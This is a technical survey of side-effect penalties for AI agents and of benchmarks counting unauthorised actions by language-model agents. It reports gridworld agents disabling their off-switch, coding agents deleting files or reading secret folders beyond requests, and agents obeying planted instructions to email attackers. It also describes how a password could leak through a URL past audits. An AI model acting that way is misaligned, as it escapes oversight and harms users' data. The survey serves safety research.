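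*Low impact* describes how a penalty on the number of things an AI affects could fail dangerously. Early in its development, an AI might model the world crudely, with each action causing only a few effects, and the penalty would work as intended. A later, better model would connect every action to everything, and the penalty would stop working just as the AI became more dangerous. Measuring the distance between world states instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny disturbances soon grow large. If any action will rearrange the atmosphere anyway, a distance-based penalty gives the AI little reason not to cause a hurricane on purpose.

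A useful measure must therefore ignore most differences but not the important ones. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, asked for a measure that captures every change a person might care about but raises few enough false alarms that some plans still count as low impact. The same conflict arises when an approval system decides which calls to interrupt.

Armstrong and Levinstein accepted that every action and inaction has an impact, and proposed several ways to filter out the impacts that don't matter. One was to describe the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if all the variables match. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any such description. The variables can't include the AI's own electricity use, because someone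 could tell from it that the AI was on, but they could include the whole county's use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Comparing probabilities also helps with chaotic effects. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and that choice ends up deciding a close election. The effect is enormous, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the AI's choice barely changes the probability of either result. On his page, Yudkowsky raises the worry that counting only foreseeable effects might permit the AI to release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

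Of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, undetectability is the closest to security theory. They argue that if all the evidence available today can't show whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person's impact was surely low. They apply the same idea to an AI by considering how much evidence from, say, fifty years in the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether anyone had switched the AI on. The less evidence the reasoner needs, the greater the AI's impact. Goguen and Meseguer similarly compared a history with its purged version, but their observer saw only a computer's outputs, while this one can sample the whole future world.

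*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by their causal impact. Its lowest level, "observation only", is for agents that can't affect their environment at all. Physically, no such agent exists. An agent that fetches web pages, for example, at least adds lines to logs. The level therefore makes sense only if someone has already decided which effects to leave out.

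### Three baselines

The later literature writes the agent's total reward for a step in the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used:

total = task reward − β × *d*(*s*; *b*).

Here *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *b* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β is the weight. The weight lets an agent distinguish necessary damage from needless damage. Walking around a vase takes little extra time, so a moderate penalty is enough to save the vase. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the agent will break them despite the penalty if the omelette earns enough reward. A flat ban on irreversible actions would also save the vase, but it would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

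The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues imagined a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They called this behavior interference. An agent that has to keep everything as it was would also have a reason to stop a clock.

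An inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the current world with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is still penalized for the intact vase after it collects the reward. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI cures cancer, then keeps the world's annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure.

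*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to undo the rescue.

Comparing outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed damage, though. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing more. The usual fix is to use a model of the environment to simulate doing nothing for many more steps, once from the state after the action and once from the state without it, and compare the two futures.

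Even that repair leaves a gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent going to the shops. The agent has to open the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside with the door open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the baseline includes the broken vase and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stayed at home would reward closing the door.

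Closing the door is a welcome form of offsetting, but putting the rescued vase back on the belt is unwelcome because saving it was the point of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both. Krakovna and colleagues adopted it from Turner and colleagues in a later version of their 2018 paper, but in the 2020 paper they recommended returning to a baseline of inaction from the start and relying on the task reward to protect the intended result, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase remains whole. This seems a fair demand, since a designer can more easily describe what the agent should achieve than everything it should leave alone. But it brings back some of the dependence on a well-written objective that these measures were meant to reduce.

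### Doing nothing is also a choice

Two of these baselines need a definition of doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues write that a robot that suddenly stops all its motors while carrying a heavy box is "anything but passive". If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

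Armstrong and Levinstein used as their baseline a world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that it would fail to arrive. They noted that people would probably try again after a failure, so the baseline would soon contain a working AI too. A similar problem arises with two AIs if each takes over when the other stops. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so both score close to zero on impact even though together they transform the world.

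Krakovna and colleagues replied in 2020 that a baseline needn't be safe or sensible, because it represents what happens by default and is used to filter out results the agent didn't cause. They left open how to choose it. Others have included a person in the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which the reference point is the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares a person who receives an AI's advice with the same person acting alone, which someone could in principle observe. But people lose skills they stop using, so the unaided person gradually becomes less like the one the baseline describes.

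The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured impact of an agent that looks up a clinic's Saturday hours. If "nothing" means that nobody looks, the agent's fetch adds a log entry, a timestamp and perhaps a cached copy. If it means that the user looks up the page herself, the fetch has almost no impact, because most of those traces would exist anyway and her own browser might reveal more about her than the agent does. Neither baseline is wrong, and a label such as readOnlyHint doesn't specify which one applies.

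*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tries to avoid baselines, since working out what would have happened requires a known causal model. It trains a function on random behaviour so that the function's value tends to rise over time. States with more broken vases come later, so they get higher values, and the agent is penalised for each step that raises the value. But the penalty applies to any irreversible step, whoever caused it, so it seems to bring back the incentive to stop the customer from eating the sushi.

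### Counting lost options

The other choice is the deviation measure. One candidate from information theory is empowerment, the Shannon capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment but found that it measures the wrong thing. A button that can cut the power to a million homes counts as one bit, since the agent either presses it or doesn't. If someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if the notes affect nothing else. A web server's access log is a record of this kind. Channel capacity is the right quantity for assessing leaks, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of damage.

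Reachability comes closer to what people mean by damage. Krakovna and colleagues defined the reachability of a state *x* from a state *s* as

reach(*s*; *x*) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ,

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *s* to *x*, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81. A state the agent can never reach has reachability 0.

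Earlier methods asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. After one irreversible act it can't, and the penalty is then at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all the states in the environment:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(reach(*b*; *x*) − reach(*s*; *x*), 0),

where |*S*| is the number of states. Suppose a world has 100 states and γ = 1. If breaking one vase puts 20 of them out of reach for good, the penalty is 0.2. If breaking a second puts another 15 out of reach, it rises to 0.35. The "max" means that only losses count. If some states become easier to reach, the formula gives no credit and makes no charge.

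Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things someone might want done. For each one, Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of that kind the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

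total(*s*, *a*) = task reward − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The division makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ loosely represents the designer's estimate of how likely the task reward is to be wrong.

The vertical bars take the absolute value, so gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues penalised gains to discourage agents from resisting correction. Suppose an agent foresees that someone will shut it down if it does nothing. Disabling the off-switch would preserve its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so compared with being shut down, it would gain options and lose none. A measure that counted only losses wouldn't penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues objected that penalising gains also hinders an agent from making improvements.

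Apart from that disagreement, the measures are similar. Two reviews, *Low impact agency* (2023) and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), follow Krakovna and colleagues in treating both measures as weighted sums of differences in value. The designer chooses which things have value and whether to count only losses or all changes.

### Keeping future tasks possible

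These definitions began as intuitions about keeping options open. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a reason for them. They argued that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, if a robot breaks a vase, we can't ask it to put flowers in that vase afterward.

Their agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to do future tasks. Each task is to reach a goal state drawn at random from all possible goal states, and its value is γᴺ, where *N* is again the number of steps to the goal. If the only possible task were returning to the starting state, this extra reward would be the same as the older reward for reversibility.

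By itself, the extra reward encourages interference. Once a person eats some food, no future task can use it, so the agent gets more reward by taking the food away first. To prevent this, an imaginary reference agent follows the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. Both agents then head for the future goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *m*, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The real agent therefore gains nothing by being closer to the goal than the reference agent, but gets less if it is farther away. With γ = 0.9, an agent two steps from the goal gets 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 if the reference agent is four steps away, the same reward it would get if it were four steps away itself.

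When each action has only one possible outcome, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in this case, no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, so an agent with no task has no reason to interfere. Random outcomes make the problem harder. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone that one time and not break the vase the other nine. To do this, it would have to compare the results of its actions with what would have happened on that occasion without them. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by fixing the random numbers, but how to make it elsewhere is unclear.

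### An agent reads a password

Suppose an agent has two moves left in a session, and a file holds the four-digit code to a locked account. On its first move, the agent either reads the file or does nothing. On its second, it may make one attempt to open the account. Each of three auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 if it is met at the end, with no discounting. The state includes the agent's memory, so an attempt is certain to succeed if the agent has read the code and has a 1 in 10,000 chance if it guesses.

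| Goal at the end | Best chance after doing nothing | Best chance after reading | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account open | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Account locked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| File unaltered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.3333 |

Reading the file scores zero on a measure that counts only lost options, because the agent can still do everything it could before. It scores 0.3333 on a measure that counts any change. Turner and colleagues' formula divides the penalty of 0.9999 by 2.0001, the sum of the values after doing nothing, which gives about 0.5. With their default λ of 0.67, reading the file reduces the agent's reward by about 0.33.

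If the state leaves out the agent's memory and describes only the file and the account, it is the same whether the agent reads the file or does nothing. In both cases, the file is unaltered and the account is locked. Every goal therefore has the same value in both, and every measure of this family gives zero, whichever auxiliary goals are chosen. This matters for language-model agents because their memory is largely the text in their context, and someone modeling a file system would have no particular reason to include that text.

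Relative reachability in its exact form works a little differently because it counts states instead of goals. If the state includes memory and the agent can't forget, reading the code makes every state in which the agent doesn't know it unreachable, so the score rises above zero. Letting the agent clear its memory removes almost all of this loss. It would be odd to rely on this score, because it would penalize the agent for losing its ignorance, when the danger lies in what the agent can now do.

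*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes the agent's beliefs directly in a version of attainable utility preservation. Each auxiliary function assigns a number to every state of the world, and the penalty is the average change in the number the agent expects. Doing nothing leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. If the new beliefs include what the file said, and one auxiliary function is 1 when the code is 4831 and 0 otherwise, reading that code raises that function's expected value from 0.0001 to 1.

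Nayebi's penalty now counts the read, but it also counts harmless learning. Suppose the only auxiliary function is 1 when the clinic opens on Saturdays and 0 when it doesn't. An agent that thought the two equally likely would receive a penalty of 0.5 for finding out. The penalty measures how much the agent has learned about whatever the functions describe, so it would track danger only if the functions were chosen carefully.

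### Objections about states and goals

The password example shows how much the measured side effect depends on how the state is described. Amodei and colleagues had already warned of this with the example of a spinning fan, which a designer can represent as either a constant feature of a room or a constantly changing one. The way distance between states is measured matters too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions, and concedes that it can't distinguish a small displacement from a catastrophe if both shift the same amount of probability. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the largest difference in probability, has the same weakness.

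These measures are hard to scale. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds, where researchers have mostly tested these measures. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that the measures need observable states, while advanced agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe fully. One reply is that attainable utility needs only estimates of how well the agent could pursue a modest number of goals. Nayebi suggests computing distances within a language model's internal representations, but says that extending such signals from chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to agents that use tools for hours will require richer data.

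Designers can't be sure of choosing the right auxiliary goals, but Turner and colleagues argue that they may not need to. Going hiking makes it harder to reach the airport on time, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. If abilities are linked in this way, preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve the ability to pursue the goal the designer should have specified. In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, randomly generated goals were enough.

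This approach works well for broken equipment but much less well for secrets. A smashed machine affects many goals, while a four-digit code affects only those that involve one account. The average change in the password example would be zero without the first row of the table, so someone has to have thought of the account, which is the same problem as having to list vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning from human feedback which states deserve more weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts the weight of the penalty as failures occur. An overseer might flag a password as sensitive even if nobody had written a goal about it.

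### Designed for mistakes, not attackers

Researchers first developed all these measures to protect against a badly written objective. Turner and colleagues describe a designer who writes a reward function, watches the agent, corrects the function and tries again. The penalty keeps the agent from doing anything irreparable in the meantime. Their scenario doesn't include anyone trying to obtain the agent's secrets.

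Suppose the agent has read the code and then fetches a page from a stranger's server, putting the code in the URL. The agent could already open the account, so the fetch doesn't change its abilities, and attainable utility preservation gives the fetch a score of zero, even if the state includes memory. But the stranger's chance of opening the account goes from 1 in 10,000 to certainty. The score would rise only if the model of the environment included the stranger and predicted that they would affect one of the agent's auxiliary goals, such as keeping the account locked.

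Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately left a similar gap in their scheme. An AI with no impact would be useless, so they exempted the content of its messages from the penalty. They made clear that this confines the risk to the message but doesn't make the message safe. An agent's query string is also a message, so it can carry the same risk.

The measures could still limit some attacks. If planted text tells an agent to delete its user's files, the deletion removes options and incurs a penalty regardless of where the instruction came from. This works only if the attacker can't alter the penalty. Nayebi considers an adversary who can rewrite the agent's values and proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the altered agent will ever break the safety rules. The proof has the same form as the argument about file deletion. Nayebi also shows that an efficient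 randomised check is possible over a fixed, moderate number of steps.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, relies more on agreement between the parties. They specify in advance which outside things count, such as ledgers, databases, security permissions and communications with third parties, and the agent's internal reasoning is excluded. An action has a side effect if it changes the probable next state of at least one of these outside things, compared with an agreed null action, and the agent can't freely and immediately undo the change within agreed limits of time and cost.

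By this definition, reading the password has no side effect, since it alters nothing on the list. Whether the clinic fetch has one depends on whether the parties take "third-party communications" to include web requests. If they do, the fetch and every other external read have side effects, because the agent can't recall a request once it has sent it. If the parties meant only emails and messages, the agent could send the code to a stranger by putting it in a web address, and the contract would count no side effect.

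## Controlled experiments with agents

Researchers who build the simulated world an agent acts in can record every change the agent makes and compare those changes with what the user asked for. They tested the impact measures this way and now use the same method to count unrequested changes by language-model agents. But a simulated world contains only the effects its builders put into it, so these experiments can't detect an effect the builders left out.

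### The gridworlds of 2018

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Two of these were the sushi belt and the vase on a belt. In a third, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the box ends up where the agent can still move it.

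The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They scored the agent's behaviour from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired one, and the agent had no access to this score.

In the box world, an agent with no penalty scored 0, as did an agent penalized for making the baseline state unreachable. The second agent can't fully undo either push, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so both routes get the same penalty. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than the other push does.

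In the two belt worlds, however, the agent was safer with no penalty than with a badly chosen one. With no penalty, it scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. When the baseline was the starting state, it scored 0 in the sushi world under both measures because it took the dish off the belt. When the baseline was inaction from the start, it scored 0 in the vase world under the discounted version of relative reachability because it put the rescued vase back.

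A fourth world, taken from Turner and colleagues' 2019 work, let the agent disable its own off-switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for every change did not. This supports Turner and colleagues' reason for penalising gains.

Krakovna and colleagues had two advantages that a designer would usually lack. They used a perfect model of each world to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. The results show that a good weight exists in each world, but a designer without the hidden score might not find it.

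The agent also received the full state of the board at every step. Observing the board had no side effects in these worlds because the rules did not specify any.

### SafeLife

We can learn little about large, changing environments from a gridworld with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can grow into a large one.

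The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. There are often green patterns nearby, and disturbing them doesn't affect the agent's score. They represent things a designer didn't think to include in the reward.

Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects by comparing the green cells after the agent acted with those in the same level without an agent. Because some levels contain random growth, they sampled 1,000 states from each version and compared the averages. They called this a heuristic for SafeLife and left a full account of side effects to theories of causality and moral responsibility. They also warned against training agents on this score, because an agent could learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

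Their own agents learned the tasks but still caused side effects. These fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents stopped wandering, and then levelled off while performance kept improving. Adding a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped a little in static levels. In levels with random growth, the agent destroyed the sources of growth to prevent new cells, which is the same problem as in the much smaller sushi environment.

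Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The 2019 version of the method used many random auxiliary goals, which would have taken far too long to learn in a world with billions of states. Instead, they trained a small neural network to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number, without specifying which cells mattered, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal.

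They compared this agent with four others, including one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. For each of four tasks, they generally used four sets of eight levels and five repetitions per set. Training took five million steps, or six million on one task.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
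| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These numbers vary with the levels. In a separate test on three randomly generated sets of levels for the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the levels used for training. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the weight. At five times the default, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

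In two of the static tasks, the agent with the crude penalty on changed cells caused fewer side effects than the agent with attainable utility preservation, but it earned less reward. Almost any unplanned change in a static level affects a green cell, so the crude penalty came close to measuring the hidden score. In levels with random growth, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

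In SafeLife, the agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells, and seeing them has no effect. But the eight cells around the agent freeze, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. This is a side effect even though the agent hasn't added or removed any cells. The designers added the freezing so that an agent could build patterns one cell at a time.

### Counting unrequested changes by language-model agents

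In most tests of language-model agents, researchers write down what the user has allowed, let the agent work, and count what it did beyond that, instead of using an impact formula.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 tasks with simulated email, calendar and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the writes the user has authorised. In one type of task, for example, the user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent might also comment on a linked internal ticket without authorisation. A program extracts every successful write from the record of the run, replays the writes to see whether they achieve the goal, and marks any write that isn't on the list.

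Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised write. In half of those runs, someone outside the organisation could see at least one such write. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but this figure includes runs of 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask before writing anything. These tasks have no goal to miss, so every run counts as successful. Without them, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write.

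Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. In a smaller study, a prompt with a confirmation policy reduced runs with unauthorised writes by 52–71% for three models, but their rate of meeting the goal also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

SABench can detect when an agent wrote more than the user allowed, including a write that a check of the final state would miss. But the scoring program ignores reads. The prompt also contains the whole starting state, so the agent hardly needs to look anything up.

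In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for tasks that lead coding agents to cause harm. A language model makes a small, innocent change to an ordinary task and writes a test for a specific harm. The changed task becomes a candidate if another agent completes it and triggers that harm. In one example, the user asks for a script that appends one file's contents to another, without adding them twice if it is run again. The agent meets this condition by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to touch.

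Chen and colleagues kept the 150 best of 1,046 candidate tasks and gave them to newer models. On average, the models completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm being tested for. Each task was included only because an agent had already done damage on it, so the second figure can't be used to estimate how often coding agents do damage in everyday work. The experiment does show that stronger models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, often repeat mistakes that weaker models made. The benchmark also undercounts harm, because each test checks the final state of the files for one designated harm, and an agent can pass after causing a different one. An agent that read a private file would normally pass too, because reading doesn't change the files.

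*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts some reads as overstepping. It defines overstepping as taking an action that the user hasn't authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes the environment or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the shell history or the folder of login keys. The list settles in advance which reads matter, and MCP's interest group might do the same with a label for secrets.

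Qu and colleagues first placed a recorder between the agent and the command line. But coding agents have built-in tools for reading and searching files, and the recorder missed these reads because they never pass through the command line. The researchers therefore also collected the stream of events that each product emits about its own activity. They point out that the verdict leaves out any action the observer misses, and they concede that they still cannot score some actions outside the command line.

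One study ran four coding agents on 500 harmless requests, for about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and some agents delete an old file with the only copy of a company's production passwords. The agent program mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unauthorised changes or sensitive reads in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a program that tends to stop and ask. These combined rates don't show how common the reads are.

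The wording of the prompt also affected how often agents overstepped. In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, three models overstepped in 0.0–3.9% of runs when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to. When Qu and colleagues removed only that passage, the models overstepped in 15.8–21.1% of runs. In the larger set, which also varied several other features, the effect for one model was 2.6 percentage points, down from 17.1. A benchmark that states the limits in its prompts may therefore make agents look more careful than they would be with ordinary users, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

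A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), adapts the scenarios to each combination of agent and model instead of using the same set for all. Over 10,000 runs, 19.51% of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. Because the method searches for scenarios that elicit such actions, this figure is also a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

### Four effect types

All these benchmarks evaluate an agent after it has acted. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) asked whether a model behaves better if its tools' effects are declared in advance. They borrowed the idea from Lucassen and Gifford's effect systems, but in their version the tool's builder declares the effects.

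Their simulated world, EffectWorld, has four types of tool, each with a rule of conduct.

| Type | Meaning | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Find the date of "next Friday"; estimate a delivery | Don't call it if the value is already known |
| READ | Looks at state without changing it | List emails; search for products | Don't repeat it unless a write has come in between |
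| WRITE | Changes state in a way someone can correct later | Create an event; add an item to a cart | First read the state it changes |
| DESTRUCTIVE | Makes a change nobody can take back | Send an email; place an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

The boundary between the last two types depends on consequences. Sending an email is DESTRUCTIVE, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because its recipients can't unread it. Each tool also declares which resources it reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. With this information, a program can replay a run and determine whether the agent broke a safety rule, without a person or another model as judge.

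Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on correct solutions to 2,988 office tasks and roughly 15,000 public examples of tool use. They then tested it on three sets of new tasks:

- 498 office tasks of the kinds it had trained on
- 775 office tasks that included new kinds of request and irrelevant tools
- 547 online-shopping tasks, with 17 tools it had never seen

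In the main experiment, the model was given each tool's name, description and parameters, but not the types. The system prompt stated the rules in words. On the first set of tasks, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation before training and none after training on the first version of the data.

The habit of asking first didn't carry over to the shop. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls, while a model trained on a cleaned version of the data made 24. Training seems to have tied the habit to particular tool names. The trained models also failed to read an order before changing its delivery address, which reduced success on these tasks from 88% to 38–45%. Too little reading can be dangerous as well, which is a reason not to require confirmation before every read.

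Kovalenko and Redchych next added each tool's type to its description, where the model could see it. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples to weaken the link with particular names. In the shop, unconfirmed destructive calls fell from 24 to 19, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but there were only 28 tasks of this kind, so the number rose from 9 to 14. The untrained model, which saw no types, succeeded on 75% of these tasks.

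The evidence that showing types helps is weak. The experiment changed the descriptions and the names together, so it can't separate their effects. Each version of the data had only one training run. No model had more than four billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of the same labels. The simulated user also makes the task easier, since it approves any proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong item.

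The declarations made the rules checkable, but only for effects the simulation contains. The simulated shop's state consists of products, the cart, orders, addresses and payment methods. The shop has no search history and no owner who might look at one, so a search for pregnancy tests reveals nothing to anybody. On a real shopping site, the same search would tell the shop what the customer was looking for. The type READ also covers both searching a shop and listing the user's own emails. Its rule is about wasted calls, and no rule limits what an agent may put into a search.

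The label "PURE" has the same limitation. Estimating a delivery is PURE in EffectWorld because the simulation computes the answer from the arguments. A real agent would probably have to ask a shop or a courier, which would learn the destination. EffectWorld also classes getting the current date as PURE, although on a real computer the answer comes from a clock and changes from day to day. Both tools are PURE because the simulation implements them that way. A developer who copied the labels onto real tools would have to recheck each one.

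### Exempting reads from an audit

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) more directly tested the practice of letting reads run unchecked. It used published logs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office work, chat, travel and banking while instructions planted in the tools' results are meant to divert them. The logs include 629 runs under attack, and the attack succeeded in 300 of them.

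The defence audits the agent's calls in two stages. Before the agent starts, a language model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a plan. The plan specifies which tools the task needs, some of the values they should receive and, where it matters, the order in which to call them. Planted text can't influence the plan because the planning model isn't given any emails or web pages. An ordinary program then compares each of the agent's calls with the plan and flags those that don't fit.

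In one task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The plan lists calendar and contact look-ups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, which the agent followed in the logged run. The audit allows the look-ups but blocks the email because no step of the plan involves sending one.

Plans often leave out something an honest agent needs, and many of the resulting false alarms are look-ups. Shavit therefore sorted all 69 tools by hand from their descriptions into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read, which fetches a web page. Shavit then exempted local reads from the audit. The results on the 76 tasks held back for testing were as follows.

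| Policy | Attacks that succeed at the harmful step | Ordinary calls flagged | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.7% | – | – |
| Full audit | 2.0% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| Full audit, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 13.9% | 23.2% |
| Full audit, local reads and web fetch exempt | 5.8% | 8.6% | 17.5% |

Exempting 44 tools from the audit left the attack rate unchanged and removed almost half of the flags on ordinary calls. Exempting one more tool, the page fetch, nearly tripled the attack rate, an increase of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.8). MCP's schema would let a developer mark all 45 tools as read-only, so that hint alone would not distinguish the page fetch from the other 44. However, auditing page fetches also flags ordinary ones, which made up 12 of the 73 ordinary calls that the full audit flagged in one set of plans.

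The experiment assumes that local reads do no harm by themselves, so the unchanged 2.0% isn't evidence for this. Shavit defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that isn't a local read, so the measure leaves out the exempt calls. Exempting them could change the result only indirectly. An exempt read might complete a step of the plan and so make a later call permissible, or it might escape a check that would have made later calls with the same values suspect. Neither effect changed the 2.0%.

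A different measure counts an attack as stopped only if the audit flags its first malicious call of any kind. By that measure, the exemption raises attack success from 3.3% to 11.4%. Shavit reports both figures and discloses that the harmful-step measure was added after the exemption turned out to change which call comes first. The argument for the harmful-step measure is that a malicious email search does no damage if the audit then stops the agent from sending the result. This reasoning fits the benchmark's attacks, nearly all of which do damage through a write or an external call.

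Auditing the page fetch wouldn't necessarily protect the user who asks about a clinic's Saturday hours. The plan would include the fetch tool because her request needs it. The audit could catch a line of private email in the URL only if the plan restricted what the URL may contain, and 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans don't restrict any argument.

A simpler version of the audit checks only tools and values, not the order of steps. When local reads were exempt, it blocked a call in 8.8% of ordinary tasks and let 4.3% of attacks through. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs with GPT-4o, that defence let 6.5% of attacks through without reducing the number of tasks completed, so much of the protection probably comes from withholding tools the task doesn't need.

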